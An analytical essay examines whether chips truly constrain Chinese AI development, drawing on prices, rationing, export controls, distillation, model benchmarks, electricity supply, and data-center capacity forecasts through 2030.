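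The "quarter" is a poor starting point because it covers data centers of every kind, and China has only about 5 to 11 percent of the world's AI computing. Estimates of the American lead in AI computing, mostly seven to nine to one, count China's idle chips as if they were working. If a third of China's chips were idle and every American chip were busy, a seven-to-one lead would be more than ten to one in working chips. Huang could still be right that China has enough for its own purposes, however much the United States has.

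### When a limit binds

A limit binds if loosening it slightly would raise output. Economists call the gain from one more unit of a resource its shadow price. For a company that uses its resources as well as it can:

shadow price × unused amount = 0

If some of a resource is left over, one more unit of that resource is worth nothing. But an H100 and an old Ascend 910B are different resources if they cannot do the same work, so idle 910Bs would not make another H100 worthless.

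Suppose a company has 100 new chips and 1,000 old ones. Its training work runs only on the new chips and earns $3 per chip per hour. Its smaller jobs run on the old chips and earn $1 per chip per hour.

| | New chips | Old chips |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | 100 | 1,000 |
| Number the available work could fill | 300 | 400 |
| Busy | 100 | 400 |
| Idle | 0 | 600 |
| Extra income from one more chip, per hour | $3 | $0 |

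More than half of the company's chips are idle, yet it would pay up to $3 an hour for another new chip, which might cost its owner only $1.50 an hour to provide. The shortage would end only when the company had 300 new chips.

The answer changes if three old chips can do the training work of one new chip. The 600 idle chips could then replace 200 new ones, so the company could do all its training and would have no reason to buy another new chip. Huang's argument relies on this kind of substitution, so whether it holds for China depends on how well the country's idle chips can do the work of the scarce ones.

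A shortage of chips also leaves data halls empty, so Huang's "ghost datacenters" cannot show that China has enough chips.

### Signs of a shortage

Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, list four signs that a shortage is holding an economy back. They wrote about workers' skills, but the logic fits any input:

- Its price is high.
- Output rises when more of it becomes available.
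- Companies go to trouble and expense to get around the shortage.
- Activities that need a lot of it are rare.

They warn that market prices can mislead where sellers ration, so rationing needs a check of its own.

Prices show that the newest chips are scarce in China. In December 2026 Chinese buyers were paying between 2.5 and six times the American price for a server with Nvidia's B300 chips, and the American price already includes Nvidia's profit. Smuggling costs push up what sellers charge, but buyers would not pay it if they could do the same work on idle chips, so the server is worth at least that much to them.

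Prices also show that older chips are poor substitutes for newer ones. Customers in western China were paying about 40 percent less for the same rated computing power on a Huawei 910B than on an H100. If the two chips were interchangeable, customers would switch to the cheaper one until the discount disappeared.

Rationing was widespread in 2026, when Zhipu and Moonshot turned away subscribers, but the shortage began earlier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," according to Time. Three months earlier, Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Center had warned of overbuilding. RAND noted in June 2025 that ByteDance and Baidu were complaining of too little computing, and Reuters reported the next month that utilization in state-backed centers was 20 to 30 percent. The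 shortage and the glut therefore overlapped for at least a year.

According to RAND, the state allocated AI chips inefficiently, while developers who had too few ran fewer and smaller training jobs.

Chinese companies have also smuggled advanced chips, rented them abroad and ordered millions of weaker graphics cards at high prices. Moonshot prefers to rent from overseas providers, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. After the United States restricted such rentals in November 2026, Moonshot looked for computing in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it could train on their processors. It also gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. Moonshot would have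 had little reason to turn to Indonesia and Europe first if it could have used idle chips in China.

The same rule left data centers elsewhere in Asia with spare computing capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Customers want to use those chips but the law now prevents them, so idle chips do not always mean a lack of demand.

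Santos and Hani call the last sign "camels and hippos," since a desert has many animals that need little water and few that need a lot. Chinese AI developers do appear to economize on computing power. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that they pursue efficiency largely out of necessity. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts," in which only part of the model runs for each token. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" cuts the work of relating each token to the rest of the text, and other developers store their models' numbers in as few as 4 bits. American companies use such methods too, so this is weaker evidence than the prices.

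### What happens when the supply changes

The most direct test is to change the supply of chips and see whether output changes. The November rule comes closest to this, because it threatened to remove much of some companies' computing at short notice.

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the interval could stretch to 12 months or longer if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, and that capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. K4 might then arrive around mid-2027.

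Zhipu, also called Z.AI, had hoped to finish its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026. One source said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

If these accounts are right, the idle chips in China cannot replace the rented ones, at least for these companies. But the accounts are forecasts from unnamed people, and the Moonshot forecast assumes a complete cutoff. The rule is less drastic so far, since existing suppliers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission and US officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

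Zhipu was also delayed partly because American companies had become better at stopping it from training on their models' answers, and its model was behind schedule before the rule could have had much effect. Moonshot's next release, K4, is a better test. At Moonshot's usual pace, K4 would appear in January 2027. If it does so after a real loss of overseas computing, the case that chips are the limit will be weaker.

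### Training, inference and ordinary cloud computing

Idle chips help least with training large models. In 2025 Chinese officials urged DeepSeek to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they never completed a successful training run, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*, which relays a Financial Times report. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. This is strong evidence that Huawei's chips were not a ready substitute for Nvidia's in training, because a capable developer failed even with Huawei's help and the government's encouragement.

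Huang told Patel that Chinese chips are roughly as good as Nvidia's H100 generation, on which developers had trained most of the models then in use. Patel replied that Huawei's 910C has only a third to a half of the H200's performance, and Huang answered that Chinese companies "use twice as many." That works only if the companies can get enough chips and the links between them are fast enough.

Huawei's systems have improved since R2. Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm, told VOA that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems for its newer chips. He said it will be clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. The limit also differs by company. Triolo said Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while other developers mix Nvidia and Chinese chips.

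Inference is easier to move to weaker hardware than training, as DeepSeek's choice for R2 shows. Hsu argues that a trained model can run on less advanced chips as long as there are many of them. That is true, but it makes the number of chips the limit. An Asia Society article argues that Chinese companies mainly need a huge volume of decent chips to keep their services fast and cheap, and cites DeepSeek's frequent service disruptions as a sign of strain.

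Patel argued that a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* agrees that the quantity of inference computing matters for this reason. By "plenty", Huang means that China has already passed a threshold. A threshold makes sense for asking whether China can run a certain model at all, but each extra chip lets it run more copies.

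The shortage of inference chips is also more recent. In 2023 and 2024 few Chinese AI products had many users, so an extra inference chip would often have sat idle. By 2026 companies were turning customers away. Some of the idle Ascend chips could ease the shortage if engineers adapted the software, so the shortage is partly a problem of matching chips with customers.

In ordinary cloud computing, idle capacity does show that more chips would not help. Cloud computing of this kind runs on CPUs, which the AI chip rules mostly don't restrict, and utilization of companies' own servers in China was below 5 percent in 2024. Many kinds of AI also have modest computing needs. A commentary in Fortune (2025) lists facial recognition, medical image analysis, driver assistance and logistics as uses that can run on chips China makes itself.

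Most data-center capacity is still for general computing, and it is often idle. The surplus argument relies on this idle capacity to support a claim about the much smaller stock of AI chips.

### Money, electricity and talent

Chinese companies could be short of chips because they lack the money to buy more. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $162 billion each, or nine times Alibaba's yearly amount. That ratio is close to the American lead in AI computing. If Alibaba is typical, lifting every export control would still leave Chinese companies far behind, because they could not afford as many chips.

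But low spending is partly a result of the controls, since companies cannot buy chips that nobody may sell them. The controls also reduce what each dollar buys. NDTV, citing Bloomberg, reported that Moonshot's revenue was running at around $300 million a year in June 2026. At the December price of about $3 million per B300 server, a year of that revenue would buy about 100 servers, or 800 chips. At American prices, it would buy between 250 and 600 servers.

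Chan concludes that export controls and limited capital both hold back Chinese developers, especially startups. Anthropic also says that Chinese companies lack the revenue to pay for enough computing. The prices suggest that chips are the tighter limit for the richest buyers, but for startups it is hard to separate the effects of a lack of chips from those of a lack of money.

Electricity is the least likely limit on China's computing capacity. China added over 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan, nearly five times the installed capacity of all the world's data centers. About 80 percent of it was solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time, but the remainder alone roughly equals the capacity of the world's data centers. Abundant energy can make up for inefficient chips, but data centers still need chips to use it, so Huang's argument that it "makes up for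 chips" is only partly right.

Hsu's list of constraints is therefore hard to reconcile with data-center halls that have power but sit empty. It better fits the United States in 2024 and 2025, when power was the most common obstacle to building AI data centers.

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks China lacks AI researchers. Chan says that up to half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. Huang and Anthropic both praise China's researchers, though they disagree about almost everything else here. But the skills needed to run large clusters were scarce, particularly in remote centers, which is one reason chips there stood idle.

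### Beijing's own limits on chips

Chips can be the limit even if American rules are not the only cause of the shortage. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, estimated that the January 2026 export rules could give Chinese companies access to 890,000 H200 chips, according to Time. Probably fewer than 100,000 had reached the mainland by November, largely because the Chinese government withheld import approval.

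Beijing had already discouraged purchases of the weaker H20 in August 2025, days before DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips became public, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). The newsletter AI Central reports that Shanghai and other cities also began requiring state-owned data centers to buy more than half their chips from Chinese makers.

Hsu attributes Beijing's reluctance about the H200 to prudence, since Washington has repeatedly cut off chips that Chinese companies had come to rely on. The reluctance is weak evidence that China does not need the chip, because Chinese companies applied to buy it and some buyers paid smugglers high prices for it.

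For much of 2026, Beijing's restrictions were what limited Chinese companies' access to H200s, so a slightly looser American rule would have changed little, even though the companies badly wanted the chips. American rules still limited access to newer chips such as the B300, and since November they have also applied to large rentals abroad.

### American companies are short of chips too

Chip shortages in China cannot by themselves prove that export controls are working, because American companies have shortages too. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip production had begun to limit American companies in 2026. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion that year, but TSMC could not keep up with demand. TSMC's chief executive had said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce.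 Renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, and Anthropic limited its customers' use at busy hours.

Rising rents and rationing in China thus partly reflect a worldwide shortage. Differences between China and the United States show the effect of the controls. The same B300 server costs several times as much in China, and after the November rule Chinese rents rose while American rents fell.

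During a worldwide shortage, if factories are full, each chip made for China takes the place of one that could go to an American company or another buyer. CNAS gives an example from March 2026, when Nvidia was unsure whether it could sell the H200 in China and moved some of its capacity at TSMC to its next generation of chips, which American companies had already ordered. CNAS favors strict controls and uses this as an argument for them, but the trade-off is real as long as the factories are full.

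### If chips matter, why are Chinese models so close?

The most serious objection to the view that chips are the limit is that Chinese developers still make some of the best AI models in the world after four years of export controls. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed," as quoted by MeriTalk. The top American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026.

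That percentage comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores has a meaning:

chance that the higher-rated model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = about 56 percent

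Voters would therefore prefer the American model 56 times out of 100, a small lead. The 2.7 percent gap means little, because adding 1,000 points to every score would cut it to 1.6 percent without changing the 56 percent.

The gap is wider on other tests. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The Decoder reports that in spring 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro on par with an American model released eight months earlier. The Decoder adds that the center probably has a political agenda.

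Measures of the gap between Chinese and American models in autumn 2026 conflict. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash only 3 percent behind Anthropic's best model on a test called LiveBench, down from 15 percent early in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported, the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for the leading American model. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models, but that can explain only a small part of the 18-point gap.

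| Measure | Date | American leader | Chinese leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes, in The Next Web | March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% |
| LiveBench, in Mint | September 2026 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 3% |
| Artificial Analysis index, in Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | 65 | 47 | 28% |
| Epoch AI's index | Average since 2023 | – | – | 7 months |

Rankings also change with each release. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

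Gaps in months are easier to interpret than percentages, but they can be measured in two ways. The usual figure is how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* contrasts this with how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader is 12 points ahead and has been gaining 2 points a month. The follower is six months behind on the usual measure, but if it gains only 1 point a month, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's present score.

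Even a seven-month gap between Chinese and American models is surprisingly small, given the difference in hardware. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 2.6-fold a year, or 6.8-fold in two years. If American capacity has grown at the same pace, China now has about as much as the United States had two years ago. Chinese models lag by only about seven months, so something besides the quantity of chips must be narrowing the gap.

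### Distillation and efficiency

One explanation is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. This lets a developer skip some of the work of finding out what good answers look like. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The FBI and two other US agencies made similar accusations that month. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

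Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but Chinese developers' troubles support part of its claim. According to Reuters' source, Zhipu's GLM-5.5 fell behind schedule partly because distilling had become harder.

Chan thinks distillation improves a model only up to a point and that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations, which American researchers recognize. Chan told VOA that blocking distillation mainly slows post-training, which refines a model after pretraining, while limits on computing affect pretraining itself, the huge first stage of building each new flagship model. On that view, distillation can keep an existing model competitive for some months but cannot produce the next one.

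Efficiency is the other explanation. Huang told Patel that most advances in AI have come from better algorithms rather than raw hardware, and that China's researchers are its fundamental advantage. Zhipu's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, has 750 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Zhipu says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large.

Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply the value of computing but cannot replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments, which also need chips. Huang's critics have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether chips are the limit. In the example of the company with 100 new chips, a method that doubled each chip's output would raise the value of an extra chip from $3 to $6 an hour, as long as there was still work waiting. It would also satisfy demand sooner, but demand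 in China has grown faster than efficiency, as the rationing in 2026 showed.

A company can be close behind its rival and still improve with every additional chip, so a small gap between Chinese and American models does not show that chips are plentiful. It does show that export controls have not kept Chinese models far behind the frontier, and it is fair to criticize anyone who expected them to.

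### What the controls were supposed to do

People who disagree about whether the export controls work often have different goals in mind. The controls have not stopped China from building advanced AI, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not do so. RAND reached the same conclusion in 2025. Chan thinks the controls have slowed China down in the near term. Anthropic claims that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so these judgments rest on the shortage of chips and what the companies say about it.

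Critics also argue that the controls backfired by pushing China to make its own chips. Chinese chips had nearly 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, according to IDC figures cited by Chan, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 percent before 2023. Chan expects the controls to speed up China's chip industry in the medium and long term. The Asia Society article argues that Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency since 2014 and would have done so without the controls. It adds that SMIC's most advanced chips cost 40 to 50 percent more to make than TSMC's equivalents.

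Chinese chipmakers' market share is a poor measure of whether chips are the limit, because it rises when Nvidia's sales fall, even if Chinese factories make no more chips. Output is a better measure. It has grown, but Huawei's total for 2026 is still only about 4 percent of Nvidia's.

The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group that studies internet policy, rejects the idea of a race to build the most powerful model. It argues that countries gain more from using a technology across the economy than from developing it first, a view that Chan also attributes to Chinese policymakers. That is a reason to care less about who leads on benchmarks, but chips are no less important, because using AI across an economy takes inference computing, which ran short in 2026 when Zhipu limited new subscriptions and Moonshot paused them.

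## How might the shares change by 2030?

Forecasts of China's share of the world's data-center capacity in 2030 range from 5 to 30 percent. The high figure includes data centers of every kind, while the low one includes only AI sites with public plans. Both measure capacity in watts, so they don't show how much computing China's chips will do.

### The forecasts side by side

In the IEA's base case, the world's installed data-center capacity grows from 114 GW in 2025 to 226 GW in 2030. The United States would have 100 GW, or 44 percent, and China 67 GW, or 30 percent. The agency's slower and faster growth scenarios put the 2030 world total between 200 and 241 GW, but it publishes country figures only for the base case, so there is no range for China's share. Its newest outlook, from November 2026, has a slightly higher world total, with 120 GW now and another 120 GW added by 2030, according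 to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

Li reports that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering also expects China's share to reach 30 percent, up from 21 percent in 2026. Wu was speaking of "computing capacity" and gave no method, so the match with the IEA may be a coincidence. For China's share to rise from 21 to 30 percent, its computing would have to grow 1.4 times as much as the world's, so if the world total grew tenfold, China's would have to grow about fourteenfold.

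DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) gives a higher 2030 figure for the United States, 118 GW. If the extra 18 GW were added to the IEA's world total and nothing else changed, the American share would be 48 percent and China's 27 percent.

Xie and colleagues forecast only AI-oriented capacity, based on expansion plans that companies and governments have made public. They expect 48.5 GW worldwide in 2030, including 35.3 GW in the United States and 2.5 GW in China.

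| Forecast for 2030 | What it counts | World | US | China | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, base case | All installed equipment, with cooling | 226 GW | 100 GW | 67 GW | 44% | 30% |
| IEA, base case | Installed IT equipment only | 174 GW | 81 GW | 49 GW | 47% | 28% |
| IEA, base case | Electricity use | 945 TWh | 426 TWh | 277 TWh | 45% | 29% |
| Wu, in Li | Computing capacity, kind not stated | – | – | – | – | 30% |
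| DIGITIMES | Data-center capacity | – | 118 GW | – | – | – |
| Xie and colleagues | AI-oriented sites with public plans | 48.5 GW | 35.3 GW | 2.5 GW | 73% | 5% |

The property company JLL expects all of Asia and the Pacific to have 57 GW in 2030, up from 32 GW now, according to Xinhua's *AI boom drives power demand as Asia-Pacific data center capacity to double* (2026). That is 10 GW less than the IEA expects for China alone. JLL may count only commercial data centers and may leave out cooling, but with a gap this large, it is risky to combine one forecaster's national figure with another's regional figure.

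### How 30 percent and 5 percent can both be forecasts for China

The estimates from the IEA and from Xie and colleagues differ in scope. Most of China's servers do ordinary work such as payments and video, so China can have a large share of all data centers but a small share of AI data centers.

But scope explains only part of the gap. The IEA expects China's IT capacity to grow by 30 GW between 2025 and 2030. If half of that growth were AI equipment, that would be 15 GW, six times the total Xie and colleagues expect.

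The rest probably reflects which projects get announced. American developers advertise their largest projects years ahead, and the four largest campuses in the study, all in the United States, total 10.1 GW. Chinese plans are harder to find. DeepSeek and Zhipu are building data centers of at least 1 GW in northern China, according to the Russian business site Incrussia, which summarizes a September 2026 forecast by the energy research firm BloombergNEF. If each company is building that much, the two projects alone would total at least 2 GW, close to the study's 2.5 GW. The 5 percent is best read as China's share of the AI sites that outsiders can see.

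### Would China have to build faster?

China added about 4 GW of installed capacity in 2025 and would have to add nearly 8 GW a year to reach the 67 GW that the IEA forecasts for 2030. The United States added about 10 GW in 2025 and could reach its forecast 100 GW without speeding up. The forecast gain in China's share would reverse the trend of 2025, when the American share rose.

China's expansion seems to be speeding up. Everlyn and colleagues list about 50 GW of upcoming Chinese projects, in addition to the 24 GW already built. About 20 GW of the upcoming capacity has delivery dates. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. It was the first quarter in which all three spent more cash than they took in, so they may find it hard to keep raising their spending at that rate. The largest American cloud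 companies still outspend the four largest Chinese ones by about eight to one on AI infrastructure, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate that Ma cites.

Some of the 50 GW will never open. If half of it opened by 2030, China would have about 49 GW of IT power in its data centers, the same as the IEA's figure. But Everlyn and colleagues count finished halls, while the IEA counts the equipment inside them, so the two figures would match only if every hall were full.

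Forecasts of China's electricity use differ even more than forecasts of capacity.

| Forecaster | China's data centers in 2030 (TWh) | Implied starting point (TWh) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 277 | 117 | 2.4-fold |
| BloombergNEF, in Incrussia | 329 | 131 | 2.5-fold |
| Wood Mackenzie, August 2026 | 774 | about 190 | 4-fold |

*China's data centres to consume more power than South Korea by 2030* (Wilson, 2026) reports the highest forecast, made by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie. A year earlier, the firm had forecast 479 TWh, according to TechRadar's *China’s data centres will reportedly use more power than South Korea*. Its new figure is 2.8 times the IEA's, and about half of that gap exists because the two disagree about how much electricity Chinese data centers use today.

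The 774 TWh looks too high for the projects now known. Suppose that China finished everything on Everlyn and colleagues' list by 2030, filled it all, and ran it at the IEA's average rates:

74 GW of IT power × 1.35 for cooling and other support = 100 GW

100 GW × 8,760 hours × 47 percent = about 410 TWh

Companies' own server rooms, which the list leaves out, would add to this but probably would not double it.

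### Power and speed

Power is China's clearest advantage. The country generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). The IEA expects China to add 39 GW of data-center capacity over the same five years, less than 3 percent of the planned generating capacity. Everlyn and colleagues report that China's grid companies are also raising their investment by 40 percent, to more than $746 billion over five years.

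In the United States, data centers often wait for grid power. Yew and Wen cite IEA estimates that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and that waiting times for important grid parts have doubled in three years. OpenAI, which would benefit from faster approvals, has warned of an "electron gap" with China and wants Washington to speed up power projects.

The price of power matters less than its availability, because an operator can run many inefficient chips only where the grid has power to spare. Data centers in Ulanqab pay about 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 0.80 in Beijing, according to a Financial Times article by Olcott and Wu that Al Bayan republished in Arabic. For one H100 equivalent at Huawei's Horinger site, that difference would come to about $1,200 a year before cooling, or 1.5 percent of the cost of building that capacity.

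Chinese builders are also faster. Developers expect to finish many data centers in Ulanqab in 12 to 18 months, while American data centers usually take 18 to 24, according to Olcott and Wu. Building in Ulanqab costs about 20 percent less than in China's largest cities. Everlyn and colleagues say Chinese firms routinely deliver 100 MW sites in under 12 months, partly by assembling them from factory-made modules.

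China would need to add nearly 8 GW a year to reach the IEA's forecast. At that rate, finishing every site six months sooner would give it only a one-time gain of about 4 GW. The gain would be larger if faster construction let developers wait for firm orders before they started to build.

China's fast construction and cheap power also have limits. BloombergNEF reports that in some regions, connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than building it. An industry executive in Ulanqab warned Olcott and Wu that water was scarce. The central government must now approve large projects before construction begins, a rule meant to prevent another glut.

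### Data centers as a use for surplus wind and solar power

The Chinese government has another reason to build in the north and west. Operators have to switch off some wind and solar farms when they produce more power than the grid can carry or customers can use, which is called curtailment. China wasted 4.1 percent of its potential wind power and 3.2 percent of its potential solar power this way in 2024, and early data put both above 5 percent in 2025, according to IEA figures that the energy association AEA reposted.

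Ma argues that Beijing wants data centers to absorb this surplus. The energy plan for 2026 to 2030 replaces the earlier plan's term "data centers" with "computing power" and introduces "green direct connection," a link from a wind or solar farm straight to its customer. The largest data-center clusters are in the regions with the most curtailment. Ma adds that China's growing exports of solar panels have annoyed its trading partners, so using more clean power at home would also ease that tension.

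The location of the clusters fits this view, but wasted power alone could not run them. Inner Mongolia has 117 GW of wind turbines, according to Olcott and Wu. If they produce 30 percent of their maximum over a year and 5 percent of that is wasted:

117 GW × 8,760 hours × 30 percent × 5 percent = about 15 TWh

The 15 GW of data centers that companies have committed to build around Ulanqab would use about 62 TWh a year at the IEA's average utilization rate. That is four times the wind power Inner Mongolia would waste at the national average curtailment rate. The region's rate is probably higher, but even at 10 percent, the wasted wind would cover only half the demand. When the wind drops, the data centers would draw on the region's fossil-fuel plants, which total about 130 GW and mostly burn coal. Data-center owners have little reason to shut down on calm days, because the chips cost so much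 more than the power.

New projects in the national hubs must cover over 80 percent of their yearly electricity with renewables, BloombergNEF says, but they may do so by buying certificates. A center could therefore meet the rule and still run on coal at night.

### American delays

Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) reports that, in the past, about 72 percent of American data centers due within the next four quarters opened on time. The bank now expects about 60 percent of the capacity due within one year to be on time, and about 50 percent over two years. Shortages of equipment and workers usually cause the delays. Some projects were never likely to be built, since developers often apply in several regions at once and build only at the best site.

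Even so, the bank expects the United States to have about 95 GW at the end of 2027, more than twice as much as two years before and nearly as much as the IEA's figure for 2030. The forecast includes additions of 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027. The bank describes these as scheduled, but its adjusted estimate for 2026 is almost the same, so they may already be adjusted. If they are unadjusted and half arrive on time, the total would be about 70 GW.

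Many data centers that miss a 2027 opening date will be open by 2030. Delays would have to be very large to change the national shares of AI computing capacity much. If half of the new American capacity that Xie and colleagues expect never opened, while every other country finished its projects, the American share would fall from 73 to 63 percent and China's would rise from 5 to 7 percent.

Shortages of memory chips and of advanced chip packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, are holding back construction, along with limited power. The IEA says these shortages will last for years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Without them, the IEA's forecast of 1,000 TWh of electricity use by the world's data centers in 2030 would be higher.

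### From gigawatts to computing power

The IEA's 67 GW for China could support very different amounts of AI computing. Dividing by 1.35, the IEA's estimate of China's PUE in 2030, leaves about 49 GW for IT equipment. The amount of AI computing then depends on how much of that power goes to AI equipment and how much computing each watt provides.

Some assumptions can stay fixed for countries other than China. If AI equipment fills 60 percent of IT capacity in the United States and 40 percent elsewhere outside China, the United States would have 49 GW of AI equipment and the other countries 18 GW. All of this equipment is assumed to do the same amount of computing per watt, which is set to 1.

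In a scenario with plentiful chips, China also fills 60 percent of its IT capacity, or 29 GW, with AI equipment and gets 80 percent as much computing from each watt as the United States. China would need to import far more chips or greatly improve its own.

If chips stay scarce, China keeps adding about 1.4 million H100 equivalents a year, as it did in 2026. That would take 2.8 GW of new capacity a year at around 500 H100 equivalents per megawatt, roughly what Chinese sites manage now. Five years of this would raise China's total from about 3.3 GW at the end of 2025 to about 17 GW. Each watt would do 20 percent as much computing as an American one, the middle of Goldman Sachs's range for Chinese-made chips.

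| | Plentiful chips | Scarce chips |
|---|---|---|
| China's data-center capacity | 67 GW | 67 GW |
| China's AI equipment | 29 GW | 17 GW |
| Computing per watt (US = 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| China's AI computing, in American gigawatts | 23.5 | 3.4 |
| China's share of the world's AI computing | 26% | 5% |
| American share | 54% | 70% |
| American lead | 2 to 1 | 14 to 1 |

China has 30 percent of the world's data-center capacity in both columns. Its share of AI computing depends more on how efficient its chips are than on how many gigawatts it fills. Filling 29 GW with the weaker chips would give China only 8 percent of the world's AI computing, while filling 17 GW with the better ones would give it 17 percent.

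The scarce-chip case is probably too pessimistic, because Huawei's output is rising and Chinese chips should become more efficient, though American ones will too. The plentiful-chip case would require about seven times as much AI computing in China by 2030, which is hard to imagine under the export rules of late 2026.

A chip shortage would also make it doubtful that China reaches 67 GW. If only 17 GW of its 49 GW of IT capacity were AI equipment, ordinary servers would have to fill the other 32 GW, about twice what they fill today. Otherwise some of the new data halls would stand empty, and installed capacity would be below 67 GW. Edison Lee, head of Chinese technology research at the investment bank Jefferies, told Olcott and Wu that the question is whether the data centers can get enough chips.
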